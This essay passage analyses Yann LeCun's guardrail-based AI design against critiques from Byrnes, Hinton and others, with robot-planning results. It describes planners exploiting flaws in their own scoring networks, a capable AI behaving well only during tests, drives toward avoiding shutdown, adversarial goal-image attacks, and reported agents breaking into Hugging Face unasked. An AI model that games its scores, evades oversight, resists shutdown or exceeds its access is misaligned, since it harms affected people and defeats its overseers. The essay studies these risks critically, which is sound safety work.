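*Navigation World Models* (Bar, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), which LeCun co-authored, describes a model of up to 1 billion parameters trained on video from robots and people moving around. Given a camera image and a possible movement, the model predicts what the camera will see next. To plan a route, the system simulates many sequences of movements and scores each one by how closely the last predicted image resembles a picture of the goal. The paper's example rules include "never explore the edge of the cliff", and the system enforces such rules by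 adding a penalty to the score for every forbidden action and every unsafe state.

The rule is worded as a prohibition, but the formula applies what Bar and colleagues call "a large penalty", and the planner minimises the expected total. If the penalty is bigger than anything the robot could gain, it works like a hard constraint against plans that are certain to end in a fall. But a 1% chance of reaching the cliff edge adds only 1% of the penalty to the total. If every available plan breaks a rule, the planner carries out the least bad one, whereas a planner with hard constraints would find no plan and stop. The planner in *OpenNWM* (2026) also adds safety and feasibility terms to a goal score and minimises the expected sum.

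LeCun describes a prohibition, but the planner he helped build uses a penalty. Someone could build his machine with hard constraints, and "safe by construction" would then mean that it never chooses a plan it predicts will break a rule. With penalties, it would mean only that the machine takes predicted harm into account when it chooses a plan.

Even so, the navigation model has an advantage over ordinary robot controllers. Bar and colleagues note that a trained controller cannot easily take on a new rule such as "no left turns", whereas their model can follow one the next time it plans. This is much of what LeCun means when he says safety should come from the design.

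### Why LeCun rejects fine-tuning

A language model has no place for such a rule. LeCun told Thompson that its objective comes from the prompt, which he called "a very weak specification" because the prompt's effect depends entirely on how the model was trained. Developers shape the model's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Anthropic used for its early assistant, in which people rank answers to train a scoring model. On his MIT slides, LeCun proposed a replacement that would not need RLHF. The system would first plan its answer in an abstract form, under guardrail costs for factuality, toxicity and style, and a language model would then put the plan into words.

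He gave two reasons why fine-tuning could not do the job. One is a formula that appears on both his MIT and his Harvard slides:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and n is the number of tokens. If e is 1%, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.004%. LeCun concluded at Harvard that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

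The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" in the Fridman interview, as quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. It also assumes that an answer that goes wrong stays wrong.

Neither assumption fits the language models of 2026, so the argument from length fails to show a limit on what they can do. These models write correct proofs and working programs that run to many thousands of tokens. Under the formula, for a 10,000-token answer to have a 50% chance of being correct, a model could make no more than about one fatal slip every 14,000 tokens. Models manage such lengths partly because they can recover from mistakes, for example by backing out of an approach that fails or by running their own program and reading the error message. LeCun also objected that a language model spends a fixed amount of computation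 on each token, however hard the question is. That is true, but a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers spends more computation on hard questions because it writes more tokens.

LeCun's other reason, that training can't cover every prompt, has held up better. He told Fridman that fine-tuning might prepare a model for perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the prompts used in training are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and somebody can always look for one outside that set. In *Debating Technology*, a 2025 World Economic Forum panel, he called language models "intrinsically unsafe" because a user can undo their safety training by taking them outside the domain it covered. A long, correct proof shows how a model responds to a mathematician, but it is little evidence of how the model will respond to a user who is trying to trick it, so it doesn't refute LeCun's argument.

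On the same panel, LeCun said that nobody would be able to break his future systems' guardrails by changing the prompt. He is right that a prompt can't delete a term from a cost function. But the term has to recognise toxicity or falsehood in a planned answer, and nobody can write a formula for toxicity by hand, so developers would have to train it on examples, probably with people's ratings attached. LeCun more or less granted this when he told Fridman that the scoring model in RLHF is "very similar" to the objectives he wants for planning. Developers use the scoring model to adjust the language model during training, and he would use one like it to choose each answer as the system plans.

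The difference still matters, because a score that the system computes for a particular answer can rule that answer out, while a tendency learned in training can only make it less likely. Developers of language models can get some of the same benefit by adding a separate filter that blocks bad answers after the model writes them. Such a filter has one advantage over LeCun's design because it checks the finished words, whereas his guardrails score the plan, and the language model that turns the plan into a sentence could still add something false.

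### The comparison with aircraft

When LeCun called the design safe by construction in 2025, he added that choosing the objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem". He expects engineers to solve it by trial and error, with tests in sandboxes, closed environments where a mistake does no damage outside. He told Fridman that some guardrails would turn out to be wrong and that "we'd correct them". This suggests that the makers can change an "immutable" guardrail, a point the 2022 paper left unclear.

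LeCun's favourite comparison is with aircraft. In June 2023 he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, since neither existed yet, as Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune. He told Fridman that turbojets became extremely reliable through decades of refinement, without any general principle of turbojet safety. He added that engine makers have no separate safety group because a better turbojet is also a safer one, and that AI needs no special safety provisions for the same reason. By July 2025 he was saying that an AI system was about as likely to do something dangerous to at least some people as your next jetliner was to blow up.

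That last comparison claims much more than the others. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) reports that modern commercial aviation has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and that deaths per distance travelled took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100. The aviation figure is based on actual flights, while LeCun's was a forecast about machines that did not exist. If it was too early in 2023 to explain how to make them safe, it was also too early in 2025 to say how safe they would be. Even the aviation rate would not be comforting at scale, because a system that took a billion actions a day and failed once in 16 million would fail about 62 times a day.

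Aviation also had decades to learn, partly from crashes. LeCun told TIME that it would be stupid to put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it, and the magazine's editors added a note about the harm caused by aviation's trial and error. But after a crash, people on the ground can investigate it and redesign the plane. LeCun's critics doubt that people could do the same after the worst AI failures. He has called it "ridiculous" to think that getting a guardrail slightly wrong would kill everyone, but the history of aircraft can't show that he is right, because no aircraft accident could have killed everyone.

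Engineers could also judge success clearly, by whether a flight landed safely. Windows on Theory points out that a general AI system has no single outcome to track, and can go wrong in as many ways as people can misuse their own intelligence. Unlike an engine, a capable AI planner might also behave well during tests in order to pass them, for the reasons Russell gave in 2019.

Thompson said that Boeing has to satisfy a long list of regulatory requirements before it can fly a new engine, while AI had almost none. LeCun replied that AI systems for medical diagnosis and driver assistance also go through careful testing and need government approval, and that chatbots have no such rules because the risk of major harm from them is small. His examples support Thompson's case as much as his own, because in each one an agency checks a product built for one job, and a personal assistant that can write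 to anybody about anything has no single job to test.

Whether a better product is also a safer one depends on who gets hurt. An airline that buys a bad engine can lose its own plane and passengers, so it pays for reliability. When an assistant lies to a landlord to get its user a flat, the harm falls on the family that misses out on the flat, which never bought the product, and the user may well think the assistant is excellent.

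AI developers have advantages that aircraft engineers lacked. They can run the same dangerous scenario a million times in simulation without hurting anybody, and can then send a corrected guardrail to every copy of a system within hours, whereas mechanics had to visit each plane. LeCun also expects machines as capable as a rat or a cat to come well before machines as capable as people, which would let engineers make their early mistakes while the stakes are low. But LeCun said on his Harvard slides that guardrail objectives would be "shared for safety", and if every system shares a flawed guardrail, they will all fail in the same situation.

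### Mothers and assistants

On 12 August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that the industry was wrong to try to keep AI submissive. "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants," he said, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. Like LeCun's critics in 2019, he expected any smart AI to try to stay alive and gain control, and he thought it would get around human attempts to dominate it. He knew of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, that of a baby and its mother. So, according to Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, he wanted developers to build "maternal instincts" into AI, though he admitted that he did not know how.

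LeCun replied on LinkedIn that Hinton was proposing "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years", according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*. He named submission to humans and empathy as guardrails, along with many simple rules. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists two of these rules: don't run people over, and don't swing your arm around near people, especially if you're holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compared these hardwired objectives to the parental instinct that evolution gave people and many animals, which also leads them to look after helpless creatures of other species.

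The two men agreed about empathy, but LeCun's other guardrail was submission, which Hinton had just said would fail. They also differ on how to preserve a machine's care for people. LeCun would put it in a part of the machine that training cannot change, while Hinton expects that most caring machines would not want to lose the instinct, because they would not want people to die. The usual worry about instrumental convergence is that a capable agent will protect bad goals from change. If so, it will protect good ones too, provided that the developers got them right before it became so capable.

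"Submission to humans" doesn't specify which humans. LeCun told Fridman that everyone would be the boss of a staff of very smart virtual people who "do our bidding", which suggests that each machine obeys its user. But a home robot will also hear from the user's children, a visiting nurse and the neighbour who shouts at it to stop. A workplace robot may get conflicting orders from an employee and the employer who owns it. The makers have more power than any of these people because they can rewrite the guardrails. LeCun wants different communities to adapt shared base models to their own cultures, but he also told Fridman that people agree on only a small number of basic principles. Guardrails that everyone shares would therefore have to be few and general, and they might not settle whose orders take priority.

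Submission and empathy can easily conflict. Suppose a man who is trying to stop drinking tells his robot to bring him a bottle of whisky. Submission would have the robot fetch it, but empathy would make it hesitate. LeCun gave Fridman a rough ranking, in which one guardrail is to obey humans and another is not to obey them "if it's hurting other humans within limits". That exception covers an order to hit a neighbour but not the order for whisky, which endangers only the man who gave it. If submission and empathy are weighted costs, the robot compares the penalty for disobeying with the predicted suffering, but LeCun's slides give no weights.

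But a machine that gave empathy priority could overrule adults for their own good, as a good mother often overrules her child. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton's framing and told CNN that nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. She called for AI that preserves human agency.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* takes the opposite side and puts compliance first. An AI would follow a detailed specification and appeal to higher values only where the specification has gaps or is ambiguous. The essay accepts that this rules out an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. It argues that the trade is worth making because people should write the rules and decide when to break them. LeCun's exception for orders that hurt other humans might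 let a machine act as Petrov did, but that depends on what he means by "within limits", which he has not specified.

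## 2023 to 2026: Would fixed guardrails hold?

Even a fixed guardrail has to measure the right thing. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, who researches how to write cost functions for brain-like AI, argued that LeCun had not shown how to build an intrinsic cost that does so in his 2022 paper. Most of his argument also applies to guardrails, because both are fixed terms that score what a machine perceives or predicts.

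### Hunger, pain and curiosity

Byrnes starts with three drives that LeCun had proposed to build in. A machine that gets hungry when its battery runs low could charm people into recharging it, or find a way to recharge without their permission, in case they refuse. A machine designed to avoid pain benefits from making sure nobody can hurt it. Curiosity gives a machine a reason to get away from people who have nothing new to show it. All three are cases of instrumental convergence, except that the designers would have built in the motive themselves.

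Byrnes sees two problems with deleting the three drives from LeCun's design. He doubts that a machine would learn well without curiosity, and he notes that useful goals, such as designing a better solar cell, also give a machine reasons to gain resources and avoid interference. He also considers the reply that people get hungry, hurt and curious and still make good colleagues, so we should simply treat our machines well. He answers that such people also have drives towards kindness, friendship and following norms, and that being kind to a sociopath, who gets hungry too, doesn't make him kind.

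LeCun has kept curiosity in his plans. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he said that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are. When the outcome of an action is uncertain, he said, "you should take the action, observe the result" and correct the model. His example was infants who throw toys off a highchair to see whether they fall. Experimenting this way is fine with toys, but a guardrail ought to discourage a robot beside a hot stove from taking actions with uncertain outcomes, so the curiosity and guardrail terms would conflict.

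### The missing code for kindness

LeCun's social drives were supposed to make the machine considerate, but his paper gives them only a few phrases. Byrnes asks what code would produce that. Since the paper contains none, he writes out his best guess:

1. Let the robot move about, and record what its camera and microphone pick up.
2. Pay people to score each video frame on five questions: whether the robot is interacting with humans, whether nearby humans are feeling joy, whether it is in human company, whether someone is praising it, and whether someone is in pain.
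3. Combine the five scores into a weighted average, with pain counting against the total.
4. Train a neural network to predict that average for any frame.
5. Freeze the network and put it inside the intrinsic cost.

Byrnes imagines the machine strapping people into beds and keeping them on morphine and heroin drips until, delirious, they thank it over and over for not turning the drip off. The frozen network would probably give this scene the highest scores for interaction, joy, company and praise, and zero for pain. Byrnes offers the scene as one of a near-infinite number of odd cases that the network would score wrongly. He doesn't say that this particular case would necessarily happen, but he guesses that a failure of this general kind is pretty likely.

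*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls this a specification error, meaning that a hazard is missing from the rule that scores plans. Such an error can cause harm even when the machine predicts every physical consequence correctly. In the ward of drugged patients, the camera captures everything visible, but none of the five questions is about consent.

A commenter under Byrnes's post suggested the better rule of scoring a future by how people today would judge it if they knew what it contained and nobody had coerced or manipulated them. Few people would approve of the beds on those terms, so this rule fixes the specification. But the machine would still need a learned model of people's judgements, and a planner can find plans that such a model wrongly rates highly.

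### How the planner fools its own score

Byrnes worries about how the scoring network would judge scenes unlike the ordinary ones it learned from. He imagines a machine that finds it can improve its score by watching films of happy people. It then starts editing films of its own and discovers that certain strange textures score higher than any real scene. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and they have known for years that image classifiers are vulnerable to them. Normally an outsider has to search for these inputs, but in LeCun's design the machine's own planner would do so, because it is designed to find whatever scores best.

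The critic has the same weakness because it learned to forecast costs from situations the machine has already been in. A machine that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything it has experienced, and if the critic's forecast for one of them is far too low, the planner will choose that plan because of the error.

The more plans a robot searches, the more likely its harm detector is to mistake a dangerous one for a safe one. Suppose the detector misses one collision in 1,000. If the robot considers 1,000 plans that would end in a collision, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A detector that performs very well on cases chosen by a tester can therefore fail often when a planner is choosing. Researchers who build planners of LeCun's type accept the general point. *CriticJEPA* (2026) describes how optimisation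 can favour inputs on which a model's predictions are wrongly optimistic, and *Stuck in Place* (2026) states that such a planner "seeks out the model's errors".

Another commenter objected that the intrinsic cost in LeCun's paper reads the machine's internal description of the world, not raw video as Byrnes had assumed. Byrnes agreed that this might make the score somewhat harder to fool, but he said people would then have to label internal variables that they can't interpret. The world model also keeps learning while the scoring network stays frozen, so a variable that tracked crying in March might track something else by June. The commenters suggested letting the world model change only very slowly, or only between releases, with people checking each new version. That would work, but the machine would then learn very little while in use, and LeCun argues for machines that learn from the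 world.

### The delivery robot misreads a child

The delivery robot's three plans had task costs of 2 for the fast route, 5 for the slow one and 10 for doing nothing, so any harm weight above 3 kept it from taking the fast route and hitting a child. If the learned estimate of that harm is 0.1 instead of 1, perhaps because the child is wearing a costume unlike anything in the training data, the weight must exceed 30 to satisfy 2 + 0.1w > 5.

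| Harm weight | Fast route | Slow route | Do nothing | The robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | Fast |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 10 | Tie |
| 40 | 6 | 5 | 10 | Slow |
| 40, with a false reading of 0.05 on the slow route | 6 | 7 | 10 | Fast |

A very large weight magnifies false alarms along with real ones. In the last row, a shadow on the slow route is enough to send the robot back towards the child. A hard constraint can fail too. If it rejects every plan with an estimated harm above 0.2, the fast route still passes. And if the estimated harm is 0, no weight will help.

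A fixed rule that depends on learned perceptions is only as reliable as those perceptions. Making the rule immutable protects it from retraining and tampering but doesn't correct errors in perception. The robot's rule is intact in every row of the table.

### Which of Byrnes's points the replies meet

LeCun's side can reply that designers choose the drives and the training. That reply handles hunger and pain fairly well, because the design LeCun has described since 2023, with a task and some guardrails, hardly needs a machine with appetites of its own. The reply doesn't handle the solar cell case, where the reason to resist interference comes from the task.

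Another reply is that engineers can test the system and correct it. This would catch many specification errors, including the drugged patients if a tester thinks of them. Engineers could also improve on Byrnes's five questions by building the score from a language model's judgements. A current model would almost certainly condemn that ward if someone described it in words. But when a commenter raised GPT-4's grasp of human values in 2023, Byrnes said he knew of no method for turning it into a cost function like the brain's. Testing would help much less with adversarial inputs. Byrnes argues that even if engineers could reproduce a failure at will, they would have no straightforward patch, because nobody has solved the underlying weakness.

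The critic's errors on wild new plans call for a different answer, keeping early systems weak, because a machine that can't invent technology has few such plans to consider. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun made a version of this argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. He said that today's AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that progress comes gradually across many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over.

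A weak machine gives researchers time to fix its cost function, but they have to use that time. Byrnes fears that they will finish every other part of the design first, and perhaps publish it, while the cost function is still a few phrases. He compares the project to engineering a new intelligent species, where he would stop all other work until someone had settled how to make it care about people. LeCun treats this as one engineering problem among several. They would probably agree that a bad cost function is a nuisance in a weak machine and a catastrophe in a very strong one. They disagree about whether people would notice the problem while the machine is still weak, and experiments so far provide evidence on this only for simple robots.

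### Planning without guardrails: V-JEPA 2

Meta published the best-known robot test of LeCun's planning idea in June 2025. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), which he co-authored, describes a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts a compressed description of what will happen next and leaves out details it can't predict, such as the exact flicker of every pixel. The team first trained the model on more than a million hours of video, then used under 62 hours of robot arm recordings to teach it how the arm's movements change the scene.

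To give the arm a task, a person shows the system a picture of the result, and the planner looks for the movements whose predicted end is closest to it, planning again after each move. The team tried this on arms in two laboratories that were absent from the training data, with ten trials of each task in each laboratory. Averaged over the two, the results were:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 planner | Octo, a robot model trained to imitate |
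|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

This is good evidence that a machine can plan in places it has never seen, but it isn't evidence about guardrails, because the system had none. The score measured only the distance to the goal picture, which in LeCun's formula is the task cost K without any guardrail terms. If someone had put a hand between the arm and the cup, no term in the score would have counted it. The planner did limit each movement to about 13 centimetres, but the team did this because the model predicts large movements badly.

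The team also reported that they had tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and that prediction errors build up over longer plans. Models of this family do, however, cope with bad images much better than their rivals. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), which used a simulated arm and corrupted or partly covered images, a planner built on V-JEPA 2.1 completed 83 of 180 episodes, fewer than half, while planners built on two other kinds of video model completed 12 and 1.

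### Filters that override the robot

Other researchers have added a separate safety filter to learned world models. The filter uses the world model to predict where a robot's proposed actions lead, and takes over if the robot is about to reach a state from which it can't avoid failure. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) showed that such a filter can guard against hazards that are hard to express as equations, such as spills and toppling objects, both in simulation and on a real robot.

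But the filter can fail in situations the model wasn't trained on. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on a simulated car that had never driven into a certain forbidden zone, then had the model predict what would happen if the car drove in. The model predicted that the car would jump to a safe spot somewhere else. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car enter the zone.

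Their remedy is to train several predictors side by side and treat strong disagreement among them as a danger in itself. They tested it on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one, from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Plain filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
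| Filter that also avoids uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

So the remedy cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but one episode in five still went wrong. It also overrode about 38% of the robot's actions, against 7% for the plain filter. Byrnes had seen some promise in penalizing a machine for straying from familiar situations, but he expected the obvious versions to cripple its ability to learn and do research. The arm showed a mild form of this problem when it ran out of time in 8% of episodes. The penalty is also the opposite of the curiosity in LeCun's design, which would have sent the arm towards whatever it couldn't predict.

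Seo and colleagues caution that, throughout this approach, a prediction can be wrong even when the situation is familiar. The predictors may then all agree, which would leave the filter with no signal of the error.

A guardrail also can't respond to details the model has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter "can tell apart only what the encoder keeps", the encoder being the part of the model that compresses the image. LeCun sees JEPA's ability to discard unpredictable detail as a strength, but a flinch or a grimace may be that sort of detail.

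### A penalty against a hard check

The closest test of a guardrail term so far is *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), which used LeWorldModel, a small JEPA that LeCun co-authored, to park simulated vehicles. The inputs were a view from above, the location of the goal and, for a tractor with a trailer, the current angle between the two. An episode counted as unsafe if the vehicle hit something, left the permitted area or jackknifed. The test covered three settings, with 96 scenarios in each.

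One version resembles LeCun's diagram. A small network uses the predicted future to estimate how much room the vehicle will have, and any plan with a negative estimate gets a large penalty. The other version, which gives the paper its name, uses a hard check. It translates the predicted future into positions and angles, then widens the predicted path to allow for error. It accepts a stretch of the plan only if every position in the widened path is safe and the vehicle could still come to a safe stop afterwards. If a stretch fails, the vehicle falls back on the last plan that passed.

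To decide how far to widen the path, Kim and colleagues compared predictions with real outcomes on 1,000 recorded drives kept out of training. They ranked the drives by their worst error, from smallest to largest, and widened the path by the 951st error. A new drive of the same kind should then have at least a 95% chance of staying inside the widened path.

| | Car | Tractor with trailer | Car, photorealistic car park |
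|---|---|---|---|
| Learned penalty: parked successfully | 29.2% | 35.4% | 57.3% |
| Learned penalty: unsafe | 36.5% | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| Hard check: parked successfully | 84.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% |
| Hard check: unsafe | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty version is poor by any standard. Kim and colleagues say this is because the imagined future and the safety reading both contain errors, and because a finite penalty can't certify anything. When they kept the hard check but didn't widen the path, unsafe episodes came back in two of the three settings. Widening the path to allow for error therefore helped prevent these episodes, as the delivery robot's misreading would suggest.

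This result supports treating guardrails as conditions a plan must meet, as LeCun describes them, over treating them as terms in a sum to be minimised, as his diagrams show them. Its limits also matter for his larger claim. No violations in 288 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. The 95% figure assumes that new drives resemble the recorded ones and that obstacles stand still, and it covers errors about the vehicle's motion but not failures to detect obstacles. The most important limit is that the check relies on people being able to define a collision or a jackknife in metres and degrees.

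Zhong, Liu and Wang, who work at a robotics company, make the same distinction in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026). They write that their JEPA world model "does not provide a safety guarantee". It only ranks the actions that a separate, hand-built check has already allowed. If the check allows none, the robot stops, backs up, plans again or calls a human, in that order. In simulation, the learned part of their full system still failed to predict 14% of collisions, down from 21%.

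Guardrails are harder to apply to assistants that work with text, because there are no physical distances to check. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested language-model agents whose guardrails included a world model's predictions. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not steadily improve safety. It helped with some models and in some environments, but sometimes left tasks unfinished, and it required much more computation.

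### More planning, worse plans

Researchers can now measure Byrnes's claim about the planner. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) ran a standard planner for many rounds of search and executed its current plan after each round. In one task, an agent had to get through a door into the next room, and the planner used DINO-WM, another world model that LeCun helped develop. The plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the model predicted that they were getting better.

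The positions recorded in the training data showed the agent moving half as far as it moved in the images, so the model underestimated the agent's movements and the planner drifted towards actions that were much too large. The model had passed its usual accuracy test despite this flaw. Tian and colleagues found similar losses in seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tried. In those seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

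They also tried to detect the bad plans from the model's own predictions, but did little better than guessing. This weakens the hope that a machine can detect its own errors, because the planner has already selected plans whose predicted futures look normal.

A partial repair adds a small network that infers, from two successive predicted states, what movement must have happened between them. If that doesn't match the movement in the plan, the plan gets a penalty. On the task with the door, this raised success after 30 rounds of search from 39% to 76% and added at most 3% to planning time. Retraining the model on corrected data brought success to 82%. Frequent replanning also helps. Without any repair, the planner solved 88% of the problems when it stopped each search after 10 rounds and got a second try.

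That last figure is the best evidence here for LeCun's view that engineers can manage such faults. But replanning helps only when a mistake can be undone, as when an agent ends up on the wrong side of a wall, and it can't help once a robot has hit a child. These experiments also concern errors in the world model, whereas Byrnes was writing about the scoring network and the critic. The mechanism is the same, so there is no obvious reason to expect those parts to do better, but these papers include no measurements of them.

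Outsiders can exploit the same weakness. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) found that imperceptible changes to the goal image cut LeWorldModel's success rate on one task from 87% to 32%. LeCun had said that changing the prompt could not break his systems' guardrails. This attack leaves the cost formula unchanged, as he promised, but causes failures by altering the system's representation of the goal.

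### Nobody here has tested empathy

None of these robot experiments includes a social guardrail. They measure clearance, spills, toppling blocks and the angle of a trailer. LeCun's replies to Hinton put empathy and submission to humans at the centre, but the experiments don't address Byrnes's main question, which was what code would produce them.

A test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give a planner in a simulated home a frozen score for the residents' wellbeing, let it search for longer and longer as Tian and colleagues did, and have people rate the outcomes without seeing the score. A rising score with falling ratings would demonstrate Byrnes's point. LeCun would have a much better argument than the comparison with jet engines if the score and ratings rose together over a very long search.

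### AMI Labs and the leaky sandboxes

LeCun now pursues the design outside Meta, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, describes as a Paris company building world models for industry. The company raised about $1 billion in March 2026. It says its systems will be "controllable and safe", which for now is an aim. The parking result suggests that it could make fair progress towards that aim in factories, where the hazards are physical and engineers can write down the limits.

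In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without anyone directing them to. Other incidents involving agents followed. LeCun told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and called them "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

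He repeated the diagnosis in Seoul eleven days later, this time about AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said that the companies deploying agents lacked security expertise, and that fine-tuning alone could hardly constrain a language model completely. He said objective-driven systems could check safety constraints before they act, but granted that such systems would not be simple to build. At the same event, 박 reported, he said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that fine-tuning reduces bad behaviour without ruling it out, as he has argued for years.

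LeCun's diagnosis supports his proposal in one respect. An agent that does exactly what it was asked, whatever the damage to others, behaves like a planner with a task cost and no guardrails. His formula allows for guardrails, and a planner that had to reject every plan involving someone else's computers would be safer than one that only tends to avoid them.

But he blames the sandboxes, which confine a machine from the outside, whereas his guardrails are objectives built into it. If better sandboxes would have prevented the incidents, they would have worked for a language model as well as for his design, so the incidents give no reason to prefer his. They also weaken his plan to test guardrails in sandboxes and correct the mistakes, because the sandboxes would have to contain machines whose guardrails were still wrong. In 2019 he had trusted designers not to be "unbelievably stupid" about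 safeguards. These agents were less powerful than the machines he had in mind, but he now says that leading laboratories released them into badly built sandboxes, so his reassurance can't rest on the competence of future designers.

It is unclear what "exactly what they've been asked to do" covers. If nobody asked for a break-in, the agents arrived at it as a means to something else, as Russell had warned. Hinton described the agents in nearly the same words as LeCun: "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). He concluded that such a system might derive subgoals that lead it to want to get rid of people.

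A guardrail against break-ins would also depend on perception, as the delivery robot's does. The agent has to recognise that a server belongs to somebody else. If it mistakes a real company's machine for part of a training exercise, the estimated harm is close to zero and the plan passes the check.

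## July 2025: The letter on personal superintelligence

On 30 July 2025, while LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist, the company published a letter on its website in which Zuckerberg gave a different account of what its AI was for. *Personal Superintelligence*, which is a little over 600 words long, argues that the person using a superintelligence should get to direct it, and contains nothing about cost functions or guardrails.

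Zuckerberg had introduced the slogan a month earlier, in a 30 June memo to staff that Fortune (2025) printed in full. It said the new Meta Superintelligence Labs would build "personal superintelligence for everyone". Meta had hired Wang through a deal in which it invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, the company he co-founded, which supplies training data to AI developers. The memo also introduced eleven researchers from rival laboratories. Meta needed the help because Llama 4, its latest model family, had disappointed. Critics accused the company of publishing misleading benchmark scores for it, and Meta kept delaying the largest version. The letter came out on the morning of a quarterly earnings call, so Zuckerberg could expect investors and possible recruits to read it too.

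### What Zuckerberg promises

Zuckerberg begins by claiming that Meta has seen "glimpses" of its AI systems slowly improving themselves and that superintelligence is "now in sight". He does not define superintelligence in the letter, but later that day he described it to investors as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way", according to the transcript of Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). In the letter, he writes that it is an open question what people will direct superintelligence towards.

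Zuckerberg writes that 200 years ago 90% of people grew food to survive, and that technology has since freed much of humanity for science, culture and relationships. He expects superintelligence to continue the trend, but thinks the abundance it produces may matter less than everyone having an AI that helps them reach their goals, make what they want to exist, be better friends and grow into who they hope to be. He says the most useful AI will be one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them", and that people will mostly use it through devices such as glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears.

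Zuckerberg writes that others in the industry want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity would "live on a dole of its output". He names no company, but VentureBeat took this as a criticism of OpenAI, which defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition describes what a system can do but doesn't specify who directs it or who gets the proceeds. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already written that "eventually we can each have a personal AI team", which is close to what Zuckerberg was offering, so the contrast is much weaker than he suggests.

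Zuckerberg gives safety two sentences. He writes that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta will need to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". The next sentence begins with "Still" and returns to empowering people as much as possible. He doesn't describe any of the safety concerns. The only danger he describes is that superintelligence becomes "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", which he presents as a matter of where companies choose to aim it. The letter doesn't use the word "alignment", which Zuckerberg defined in an essay a year later.

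*Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*, in the newsletter AGI Friday, adds "or if we'll be able to direct it at all" to Zuckerberg's open question. On the earnings call, he said that a system smarter than people can't learn only from people, so Meta would have to find a way for it to improve itself. LeCun's argument with Russell raises the question of what would keep the user's goals in place while the system improves itself. LeCun proposed freezing part of the machine. Zuckerberg's letter contains no answer, and making the goals personal doesn't help, because an agent that has to build up its user's business has the same reason as the coffee robot to avoid being switched off.

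### The letter against the five questions

Zuckerberg wants AI to serve the individual user's goals, and he wants everybody to be a user. In the case of the flat, the woman, the rival family and the landlord would each have their own assistant. He also told investors that every business would soon have "a business AI", so the letting agency would get one too, possibly from the company that supplies the other three. The letter doesn't discuss people who don't use Meta's products, although some of them will be sitting across from someone wearing its glasses.

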